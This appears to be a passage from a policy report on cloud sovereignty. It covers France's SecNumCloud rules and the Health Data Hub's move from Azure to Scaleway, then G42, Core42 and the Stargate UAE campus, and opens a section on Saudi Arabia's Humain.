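In a July 2021 circular, the prime minister told ministries to rely on SecNumCloud for sensitive data, and the SREN law of May 2024 made the principle a legal duty. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the law covers state administrations, state agencies and certain public interest groups, including the national health data platform.

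The duty applies to data that the law protects as secret, or that the state needs for essential tasks such as national security, public order and protecting health. Even then, it applies only if a breach could seriously harm, for example, public safety or someone's life. A ministry can run its public website on Amazon, and private companies can generally choose any provider.

Parliament has been considering whether to include local government. A Senate committee narrowed the bill because some authorities would face financial and technical difficulties. The Senate's version would give everyone a year to prepare. A National Assembly committee then widened the bill again. An amendment in the Assembly set the threshold for communes at 30,000 inhabitants and added bodies such as the fire and rescue services.

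The potential market is sizeable but not enormous. An Assembly inquiry estimated that about €1.5 billion a year of public software spending goes to non-European suppliers, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. That is more than the annual revenue Mistral expects by the end of 2026, but SecNumCloud can redirect only the part that involves sensitive data held in a cloud.

### What Microsoft told the Senate

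On 10 June 2025 a Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The exchange that became famous was about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public buyers (heise online, *Not sovereign*).

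PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that a senator asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied, as translated in All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*, but he added that it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* gives Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

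Carniaux was describing what the CLOUD Act already required, but his testimony made it much harder for public buyers to believe that a data centre in Paris or a promise in a contract removed the risk.

Carniaux's answer is not evidence that American investigators have taken French public data through Microsoft. The senator had asked for a guarantee that no careful lawyer could give, and a French provider's lawyer would have to give the same answer about orders from French courts. Carniaux was talking about services that Microsoft runs itself, so his answer doesn't settle whether a French company can run Microsoft's software safely.

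Many French companies earn money from Microsoft's business. Microsoft told an Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2026 that it leaves bidding for public contracts to resellers and integrators, and that its partners earn nearly €6 for every euro it bills in France. That is Microsoft's own figure, but it helps to explain why large French technology companies would rather host American software than replace it.

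### How the American companies responded

Google and Microsoft license their technology to French-owned operators. Amazon has kept ownership of its European service and tried to separate it from the rest of the company.

| Service | Owner | Operator | Source of software updates | SecNumCloud status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS | Thales | S3NS | Google | Qualified since December 2025 |
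| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini, half each | Bleu | Microsoft | Applied; final approval unconfirmed |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's European subsidiaries | Amazon | Not qualified, and not eligible under Amazon's ownership |

Thales set up the company S3NS to offer Google's cloud software in French data centres. S3NS's own staff run the machines. Google supplies new versions of the software, which S3NS quarantines and checks before installing.

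Bleu does much the same with Microsoft's products. According to Orange Business, it dates from January 2024 and has its own operating resources. It offers the Microsoft 365 office suite as well as Azure. The office suite may be the bigger attraction for a ministry whose staff have used Word and Outlook for decades. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported in October that Bleu had become generally available with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year.

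It is less clear whether the state can use Bleu for its most sensitive data. Orange itself says a cloud needs the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification to count as a "cloud de confiance", or trusted cloud, under French policy. By November 2025 Bleu had passed only the first milestone towards qualification. Final approval was due in the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*. Opening for general business is a commercial decision and doesn't prove that Bleu received this approval.

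Converge Digest's *Orange Business Begins Migration of 70% of IT Infrastructure to Bleu Cloud* (2025) reports that the business division of Orange, one of Bleu's two owners, reviewed more than 400 applications and decided to move 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu, but to keep highly sensitive work on its own cloud, Cloud Avenue. Orange may have done so because it already had a qualified version of Cloud Avenue and was still waiting for Bleu's certificate, rather than because it lacked confidence in Bleu.

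Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in the German state of Brandenburg. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the service can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff have access to a copy of the source code. This may protect continuity better than a licence would, because the European staff are Amazon's own engineers and know the software.

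But Amazon owns 100% of the business, which exceeds the 24% cap regardless of any technical separation. The CLOUD Act would still apply to the parent company. The service may suit a German manufacturer or a public body with no ownership rule to follow, but the French state can't use it for the data that SREN protects.

### The French-owned alternatives

OVHcloud, based in Roubaix in northern France, is the best-known French cloud company. Its founder's family controls it, and it builds its own servers. Scaleway is smaller and belongs to Iliad, billionaire Xavier Niel's telecoms group. Both sell the everyday services that most public bodies need, mainly storage, databases and virtual machines, and also rent out GPUs.

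Several French services obtained the certificate in the second half of 2026. OVHcloud announced that its new public cloud had qualified ten days after the prime minister's order took effect, according to Boero's *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (2026). LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reports that the basic infrastructure service of Numspot, another French provider, qualified at about the same time. On 1 December, Free Pro, which is part of Iliad, as is Scaleway, announced the certificate for its private cloud.

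The order can't have prompted these applications, because the process is too slow. Free Pro needed more than two years to qualify (Boero, 2026, *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*), so it started by late 2024, not long after parliament passed SREN. The providers were betting that the law would create demand, though the government had not yet fully enforced it. This is reasonable evidence that the law has increased the supply of qualified French clouds. The clearest test so far of whether customers will use them is the hosting of the national health data.

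### How the health data platform changed hosts

France created the Health Data Hub, now also called the Plateforme des données de santé, by a law of 24 July 2019. Its job is to give researchers access to health records, especially those in the SNDS, a national database built largely from health insurance claims.

The Health Data Hub chose Microsoft Azure as its host that same year. In a November 2019 study, the Health Data Hub (2024) argued that Azure was mature, covered its needs and was certified to host health data. An existing public contract also let the platform start quickly, without waiting for the French state to settle its cloud strategy. These reasons are sensible but mostly about speed.

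The choice caused trouble almost at once. There was no competitive tender, and the French data protection authority declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of American law, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. The platform therefore had no permanent copy of the main database it was supposed to share. The Assembly inquiry later called the arrangement "un échec sur tous les tableaux" (a failure on every front).

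The SREN law made a change of host unavoidable. The platform opened a call for tenders, and ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* named OVHcloud, Outscale, NumSpot, Scaleway and Cloud Temple as credible candidates. All five are French, so the law had made a French winner likely from the start. The new host was to be ready by summer 2026. The inquiry kept up the pressure by questioning the platform's interim director, Laurent Vilboeuf, in public on 17 March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026).

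In April 2026 the platform chose Scaleway after comparing bidders on more than 350 technical criteria. These covered security, resilience, performance and the ability to operate at scale, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, presented the result in the company's announcement as proof that "a credible and competitive European alternative does exist".

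Scaleway did not have the SecNumCloud qualification when it won the contract. It had the less demanding certification for hosting health data. According to Mondaq, that certification requires hosting within the European Economic Area and safeguards against access from abroad, but has no equivalent of ANSSI's rules on shareholding and immunity from foreign law. The platform accepted "the credibility of its roadmap" to the full qualification, as quoted in Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*. OVHcloud and Outscale already had qualified services, but the law that created this contract for a French company did not favour those that had qualified first.

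The timetable has slipped slightly. The law sets a deadline of the end of 2026, according to Mondaq, but in its April statement the Health Data Hub (2026) expected to manage its own copy of the main SNDS database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. Scaleway also needs its own certificate, because ANSSI qualifies services one at a time and Free Pro's qualification doesn't cover its sister company's services.

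If all goes well, the platform will have the copy more than seven years after being created. That delay harms medical research, and the supporters and critics of Azure will blame each other for it. Still, the procurement shows that the law can move an important public contract from a hyperscaler to a French company, and that the French company could meet a long list of technical demands, at least on paper.

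### Does a French operator solve the problem?

The SecNumCloud rules are meant to prevent foreign authorities from accessing the data and to keep the service running if a foreign supplier withdraws. S3NS is the best test case because it already has the certificate.

If the separation between S3NS and Google works as designed, Google cannot hand over files that a French ministry keeps at S3NS, even if American investigators serve it with a warrant. S3NS runs the machines, and ANSSI's rules require that Google have no technical means of obtaining the data. This is much better protection than Microsoft could promise the French Senate for its own cloud.

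An update could still, in theory, contain a hidden function that copies data out. S3NS's quarantine and its monitoring of outgoing traffic should help catch this, but no operator can read every line of so much software. A court order forcing Google to sabotage its own product would go far beyond the CLOUD Act's usual procedure for retrieving stored files. A secret intelligence operation seems a more realistic worry, though it could target French software too.

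The French owners are also a weakness. Thales, Capgemini and Orange all do business in the United States, which could bring them under the jurisdiction of American courts. The ownership caps don't restrict where a provider's parent company sells. ANSSI deals with this partly by requiring providers to give customers, on request, the information they need to assess their exposure to non-EU law.

French-owned clouds have the same problem. In 2024, Canadian police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud to produce customer data held on servers outside Canada, some of them in France. OVHcloud objected that obeying would break French law, but an Ontario court upheld the order in 2025. The police could bring the case because OVHcloud operates in Canada.

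A halt in updates is a harder problem for S3NS and Bleu. The American government could order Google or Microsoft to stop supplying them with software, much as it limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. To guard against such a break, ANSSI requires a non-EU supplier to guarantee the provider "autonomie d'exploitation" (operating autonomy), unless the supplier is itself qualified. This means the provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies.

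No outside company can maintain the inner workings of Azure or Google Cloud, so Bleu and S3NS must rely on their own staff. If the updates stopped, events would probably go roughly like this.

1. The servers would keep running, since they are in France and French staff operate them. Customers might notice nothing for weeks.
2. New features would stop arriving, and the service would start to fall behind the version that Google or Microsoft sells elsewhere.
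3. Researchers and attackers would find flaws in the software. The operator would have to write its own repairs, shut down the affected functions or accept the risk.
4. Customers would move to another cloud. ANSSI's rules help here, because a provider must let customers retrieve all their data in a documented format or through a documented interface.

ANSSI's definition of autonomy doesn't specify how long the service must be able to keep running, and it doesn't require the operator to have the source code. It can only be guessed how long a copy of a hyperscaler's software would stay safe once it was no longer updated, but many months seems more plausible than many years. That is long enough for the ministry to move its systems in an orderly way, provided it has somewhere to move them.

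Abilian, a French open-source software company, found the same gap when it scored Bleu on a set of sovereignty criteria. It gave Bleu full marks for legal jurisdiction, 125 out of 167 for protection from foreign law, and no credit for full autonomy. Abilian competes with proprietary software, so it is hardly neutral. It marked Bleu down on foreign law partly because the certificate was still pending, but its criticism about autonomy would still apply after qualification.

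French-owned providers also depend on American suppliers. OVHcloud's first qualified service ran on software from VMware, an American company, and every provider here buys American processors. But when a cloud is built on open-source software, its engineers can read the code, repair it and share the work with others. That makes it safer for a ministry that fears a complete break with Washington, even if the ministry has to give up some features, though a licensed American cloud can satisfy one that mainly fears a foreign warrant.

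SecNumCloud guarantees demand for companies under European control, but those companies can meet it with American technology. Each contract that goes to S3NS or Bleu creates work for French operators, but part of the money presumably goes to Google or Microsoft in licence fees.

### The trade objection and the European rules

American officials and companies see the scheme as protectionism, and the US Trade Representative's office has included it in its annual lists of foreign trade barriers. The objection has some force, because the ownership caps exclude a provider however well it protects data. Amazon's service would fail even if it were more secure than every French competitor's. The rules also require an interface and first-line support in French. Some buyers will end up with fewer services at a higher price, and the Senate committee had similar worries about local authorities.

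The French reply that ownership is itself part of the security risk, because a court can give orders to a parent company no matter how good its subsidiary's engineers are. The ownership caps treat a Chinese or Emirati shareholder the same as an American one, and the law applies only to a narrow class of public data. American companies can still take part by licensing their technology, as Google has done.

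This reply is convincing for police files or health records, but less so as the duty spreads to bodies whose data would interest no foreign government. French officials and companies also weaken it by often praising the same rules for building up a domestic industry.

France has tried for years to get the rest of Europe to adopt its approach. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafted a common certification scheme for cloud services in 2020, and France wanted the highest level to include protection from foreign law. Several other governments objected, and a 2024 draft left out the ownership requirements. The scheme appears to be unfinished. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing updated on 18 November 2026, links to ENISA's text as a "candidate" scheme.

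On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign providers. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud* describes the French scheme as the proposal's inspiration. According to the European Parliament's briefing, several EU organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

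Commentators disagree about how much the proposed act would change. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that the CLOUD Act makes it legally impossible for any American provider to meet the standards. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the proposed act is "likely to preserve the status quo", partly because it treats dependence as an information security risk and sets a legal threshold, the preservation of public order, that much public-sector activity would not reach.

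Warso and Irion have the stronger argument, since a strict standard has little effect if few buyers have to use it. France's experience supports this, because SecNumCloud existed for years before the law required anyone to buy a qualified service. In November, members of the European Parliament were still pushing to reduce reliance on foreign clouds, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Parliament and the national governments have to agree on a text before the act binds any buyer, so for now OVHcloud and Scaleway can count on legally required demand only in France.

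## G42 and the Stargate UAE campus

Abu Dhabi has taken nearly the opposite approach to France, which caps foreign ownership of the clouds that hold its most sensitive public data. G42 has Microsoft as a shareholder, sells Emirati public bodies a sovereign cloud that runs on Microsoft's servers, and is building its biggest data centre for American companies to operate.

### Who owns and controls G42

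G42 started in 2018 as an offshoot of Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon's private business group, and most of its money has come from inside the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Two years later, the sovereign fund Mubadala took a minority stake, paying with two companies instead of cash. These were Khazna and an IT services firm called Injazat, Khan reported in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*. Khazna is now building the UAE's AI campus.

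The American private equity firm Silver Lake followed with an $800 million investment in G42 in 2021, a few months after Mubadala announced that it would invest $2 billion in one of Silver Lake's funds. Because Silver Lake was getting so much money from Abu Dhabi, its investment is weak evidence of what an independent investor thought of G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024.

G42 rarely publishes figures about its shares, so it's hard to compare the investors' stakes, but it's easier to see who is in charge. Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm is G42's parent company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), and he chairs the board. At the end of 2025, the other members included Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban, the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported. Another member, Jassem Al Zaabi,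 was chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department when Silver Lake announced its investment.

G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so a foreign government that objects to one of the company's suppliers can raise it with him directly, as the US government did in 2023.

### Khazna builds, Core42 sells

Khazna is a wholesale data centre company, which means it leases whole halls or buildings to a few large tenants that usually bring their own computers. Its chief executive calls it the largest such company in the Middle East and North Africa (Alnaqbi, 2025, *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center*). G42 owns the majority, and MGX and Silver Lake hold minority stakes, according to MEED. The Emirati telecoms group e& used to own 40%, which it agreed to sell for $2.2 billion, valuing Khazna at about $5.5 billion.

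Apart from Stargate UAE, Khazna's main AI project is a 100 MW building in the emirate of Ajman. It has 20 halls with an IT load of 5 MW each, and in October 2025 it was under construction and due to open in the second half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). MEED reported that two smaller buildings in Abu Dhabi would add 60 MW and were due for completion in August and December 2026. In October 2025, G42's group also planned projects abroad, including a first 25 MW in Cairo and a 100 MW geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya.

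Core42 rents out GPUs and adds controls to Microsoft's Azure cloud so that regulated Emirati organisations can use it. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reported that its GPU business had machines in the UAE, Africa and the United States, and planned sites in France and Italy. The paper listed a 10 MW data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York as the American sites, but didn't separate finished halls from unfinished ones.

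### What the UAE wants from it

The UAE's oldest motive is income that doesn't depend on oil. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) describes how the UAE and Saudi Arabia have marketed themselves to AI developers as reliable places with land and abundant energy. The economic logic is sound because spare electricity is difficult to sell to India, but a data centre can use it to run AI services and deliver them there by cable.

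Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export business, saying in October 2026 that the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people through the UAE's network connections, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The campus announcement included no overseas customers or forecast of export revenue. When the two governments launched the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce claimed that nearly half the world's population lived within 3,200 km of the UAE. That figure looks high, because the area includes most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East but not eastern China or South-East Asia. A rough count gives about 2.5 billion people, or nearer a third of the world. Many of them also live in countries that are building their own data centres.

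Demand at home is easier to find. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 59.4% of people in the UAE used generative AI, the highest share of any country. In April 2026 the government set a target to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

The UAE also wants closer security ties with the United States. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), its ambassador in Washington, grouped the campus with the country's purchases of American weapons and its civilian nuclear programme. He didn't explain the advantage, but it is probably that an American president would have one more reason to defend Abu Dhabi if American companies depended on computers there.

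None of this requires G42 to control the computers itself. Rent would still provide income after oil, including when OpenAI exports services from Abu Dhabi. The security argument is even stronger if Americans run the machines.

### Microsoft's investment and the end of Huawei

Before 2024, G42 worked with both American and Chinese suppliers. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington has blacklisted, had supplied it with servers and other data centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023). American officials worried that G42 was too close to Beijing. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that the company had also faced allegations of links to a spyware phone app and claims that it could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government.

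Senior officials in both governments took up the matter, with Sheikh Tahnoon visiting Washington and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, going to Abu Dhabi, according to the Middle East Institute. In December 2023 Xiao announced that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware, saying "we cannot work with both sides". G42's $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, then said it had sold all its investments in China.

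Microsoft then invested in G42 in April 2024. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei* cites a New York Times report that the deal required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 had already promised to do this, but the deal made it a contractual duty to an American shareholder. That June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out, Fortune (2024) reported.

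G42 gave up its Chinese hardware more completely than its Chinese investments. According to Axios, Bloomberg found that a fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the investments, so he still oversaw them after G42 sold them. American officials probably cared more about the hardware, because suppliers often need access to a data centre to maintain their machines.

In return for its money, Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat, held by Smith. Microsoft (2024) also announced that G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, and that Azure would offer G42's Arabic language model, Jais. The two companies signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Both governments were closely consulted but are not parties to it. The agreement commits the companies to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls, data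 protection and checks on customers' identities.

Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, a figure G42's board has celebrated as a strategic investment. Only $1.5 billion of that, about a tenth, bought shares in G42. More than $10 billion is for Microsoft's own data centres and equipment in the country. Patel and colleagues also describe Microsoft as G42's biggest customer, so Microsoft is G42's shareholder, supplier and tenant, and competes with it for Emirati cloud customers.

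### How Core42's sovereign cloud works

Core42's Sovereign Public Cloud combines Azure with Core42's control software, Insight. Microsoft supplies the computers, storage and ready-made services such as databases, and keeps the data inside the UAE. Insight contains a library of policies based on Emirati regulations, including the national encryption policy. It continuously checks each customer's settings against these policies and recommends fixes. For example, if a hospital engineer left a database unencrypted, Insight should raise an alert before an auditor or attacker noticed.

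Customer control of the encryption keys is the strongest part of the design. Core42 offers an external hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that stores the customer's keys and uses them internally, so they need never leave it. According to Microsoft's general description of how Azure works with such modules, Azure uses the key in the module when it has to lock or unlock data. A customer who disconnects the module can therefore stop Azure from unlocking the data again.

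Microsoft recommends its own built-in modules for most customers and external ones only where regulation requires them, because external modules are more complicated and less reliably available. Microsoft has an interest in giving this advice, but it is right that an application can't read its data while an external module is offline.

"Customer-managed" also leaves open who looks after the module. If a ministry keeps it in its own building, neither Microsoft nor Core42 can easily get at the keys. If Core42 keeps it for the ministry, the ministry is trusting a company that the national security adviser controls. An Emirati ministry may be happy with that, but a foreign bank might not be.

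Azure normally has to decrypt data before processing it, which would briefly expose the data even if the keys were stored perfectly. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing the data in a protected part of the hardware that the cloud's operator cannot read. Customers get this protection only for the work they run there.

Microsoft still administers the servers. It describes Insight as a set of controls for using its Azure public cloud, with Core42 governing the settings on top. In Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE*, a Core42 executive says the service is more than a copy of Azure in a local data centre. That claim is fair for encryption and compliance, but S3NS and Bleu in France go much further because their own staff run the servers.

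If American investigators served a warrant on Microsoft, it would probably have to hand over whatever data it held, but they couldn't read files encrypted with keys Microsoft didn't control. Encryption therefore provides some of the protection that ownership rules provide in France. It doesn't help if the US government orders Microsoft to stop serving a customer, because Core42 could not keep an Azure service running without Microsoft. Core42's customers would have to find another cloud quickly.

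This doesn't seem to have put Emirati buyers off. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, agreed in 2024 to move its systems to Azure under Core42's controls. Core42 claims that Insight has helped more than 30 clients move important systems, and that it is helping more than 47 Abu Dhabi government bodies adopt public cloud, according to Gulf News' *With AI and data explosion, creating 'sovereign cloud' is the key*.

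### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first part of the 5 GW UAE-US AI Campus. It is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which the American AI developer OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank are building data centres in the United States. Its partners announced the Abu Dhabi cluster on 22 May 2025, a week after the UAE and US presidents unveiled the campus. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, sets out who builds, supplies and operates the cluster. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and company statements, estimates who owns the chips.

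| Part of the project | Who is responsible | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | G42, through Khazna | Partners' announcements |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Partners' announcement |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies GB300 systems | Partners' announcement |
| Network equipment and security | Cisco | Partners' announcement |
| Ownership of the chips | Probably G42 | Epoch AI's estimate |
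| Main user | OpenAI | Epoch AI's profile |

SoftBank is a partner too, but the launch announcement gave it no specific task.

The companies have been vaguer about who pays. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost of the 1 GW cluster at $30 billion, while Epoch AI projects $37.9 billion. Who pays depends largely on who buys the chips. At about $19 million per megawatt, the amount Mistral borrowed, the chips would account for at least half of either estimate. If Epoch AI is right that G42 owns them, G42 and its backers are probably paying most of the cost up front and counting on OpenAI and Oracle to repay them over many years. If Oracle buys the chips, G42's share of the cost is closer to that of an ordinary property developer.

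According to the Commerce Department, the campus's compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the US and UAE governments will work together to check customers. Al Otaiba described a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organisations accept regular audits and supervision by both governments.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, made the project sound more Emirati when he said at the launch that every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE would be able to connect its data to the world's most advanced models. His statement is consistent with the American rules, because he was talking about using AI services, while the Commerce Department was talking about access to the machines that run them. A hospital in Sharjah could use an OpenAI model running in Abu Dhabi without G42 or the Emirati government having any say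 over the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also promised to make ChatGPT available to ordinary people nationwide.

Under the deal, the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters. Neither OpenAI nor the Emirati government said how much the UAE would invest in Stargate when they announced the deal. Earlier in 2025, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. The cost of the Abu Dhabi cluster is only about 2% of that pledge, so Emirati investment in the United States may matter more to Washington than the Abu Dhabi data centre.

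These terms give the UAE data residency but little legal sovereignty at Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle are American companies, so the CLOUD Act applies to the data they control there. The UAE has physical leverage because the data centres are on its land and use its electricity. It could shut them down in a crisis, although that would badly damage its reputation with other tenants. The United States can respond more gradually by withholding the next generation of chips.

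### What is running

Khazna has built the first phase later than planned. Epoch AI's satellite images show workers clearing the land in June 2025 and two partly built 100 MW buildings that November. In December 2025, The National (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site and that Al Mubarak had promised the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026 the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The delay of about three months is modest given that Iran attacked the UAE during that period.

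*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings were complete. There is no clear public confirmation that the chips are installed or that the site is serving users. Before it can serve users, the operators have to install and connect the racks, test the power and cooling under load, and set up the software. Mistral took seven months to go from its first racks to production use at a much smaller site. OpenAI and Oracle could be faster because they have more experience and may have started filling one hall while builders finished the next.

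Epoch AI's page, last updated on 18 November 2026, gives the current IT load as zero. Its timeline marks both buildings as operational on 1 December 2026, with 200 MW of IT load, but this is a projection based on how the site looked in November 2025.

The chips planned for the two buildings would make a very large cluster. The analysis firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The Times of Israel.

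200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 1,430 racks

1,430 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ 103,000 GPUs

This assumes that all 200 MW reaches the racks, leaving nothing for storage, other equipment or cooling. At 320 GPUs per megawatt, the ratio from Mistral's and Humain's plans, 200 MW would support 64,000 GPUs. Either estimate is several times the 13,800 GPUs in Mistral's bank-financed purchase.

| Capacity | Status |
|---|---|
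| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Buildings complete, December 2026; computers not confirmed as running |
| Stargate UAE, remaining 800 MW | Planned; no clear sign of further buildings in November 2025 images |
| Rest of the campus, 4 GW | Announced in May 2025; location under review in September 2026 |
| Ajman, 100 MW | About to be delivered, December 2026 |

The Ajman building is a useful guide to how Khazna's schedules hold up. Epoch AI reckons that it fell more than a year behind.

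Khazna's chief executive said in October 2025 that he aimed to finish the whole 1 GW within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, but it assumes that builders would start eight more buildings soon after Epoch's last image of the site. The war with Iran began three months after that image, and officials have since been considering spreading the rest of the campus across the country. Khazna's target of late 2028 therefore seems more plausible, though it could easily slip.

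### A rival cloud or a landlord?

At the unveiling in May 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "American companies will operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). He presented the campus as a way to extend American technology through the region. UAE Preferred also describes Stargate UAE as a source of compute for American companies. On this view, G42 is a landlord that supplies land, power and buildings, and the hyperscalers gain capacity they would struggle to find at home.

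G42's leaders describe more ambitious plans. After meeting at the end of 2025, the company's directors spoke of expanding its "sovereign-grade compute and cloud services", and Xiao wants to sell AI abroad. Patel and colleagues partly support this view, reporting that G42 would keep a fifth of the chips under the May 2025 agreement for its own cloud and data centres, and that its GPUs dominated the Emirati market. But they also called the share of compute neither operated nor used by Americans "a tiny portion of the pie", which supports Lutnick's view.

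Each description fits different parts of the group. Khazna is a landlord. Core42's sovereign cloud is a partner of Azure, because every customer it wins brings business to Microsoft. Core42's GPU rental business competes with the hyperscalers in Texas and New York as well as in the UAE. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, its role there is between landlord and competitor, because it would rent out computers as well as space, but to American operators that deal with the final customers.

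G42's current construction appears to be much more for leasing data centre space to other companies than for its own cloud business, which may even be crowded out. Epoch AI thinks that G42, Oracle or both could buy about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year under the reported export agreements, and the first two buildings could use nearly all of them. The US has since allowed larger purchases, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), so the shortage may ease. G42 would then have to decide how to split the extra chips between Core42, which would rent them out under its own name, and the halls for OpenAI and Microsoft.

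## Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025, seven years after G42 started. According to the launch announcement, a copy of which was filed under the US law on foreign lobbying (FARA, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, 2025), Humain would operate and invest across the whole AI business and sell at home and abroad. PIF gave Humain a head start by transferring to it an older state firm, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence. Aramco mentioned the transfer in October 2025, when it published preliminary terms for its own investment in Humain.

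### Ownership, business lines and targets

PIF now owns 51% of Humain and the oil company Aramco owns 49%. The two shareholders confirmed this in a joint statement on 1 November 2026, when they completed Aramco's purchase, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the statement. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash into Humain during 2026 and adding AI, computing and digital assets. The shareholders did not give the value of those assets.

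Based on the cash alone, Humain would be worth a little over $5 billion, compared with $24 billion for Mistral. The assets raise the figure by an unknown amount. Two state-controlled organisations agreed the price between themselves, so it is a poor guide to what an outside investor would pay.

Humain's four lines of business are data centres, cloud computing, AI models and applications for particular industries. Its main model is ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic. Aramco plans to use Humain's infrastructure in its oil and gas operations, so it will be a customer as well as an owner.

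Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that in September 2026 Humain was still aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, the shareholders' statement raised the 2030 target to 3 GW. The shareholders didn't explain the increase, which may come from counting Aramco's computers or partners' data centres. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, whatever their use or owner, had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. To reach 3 GW, Humain alone would have to build more than six times that capacity in under five years.

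### What the kingdom hopes to gain

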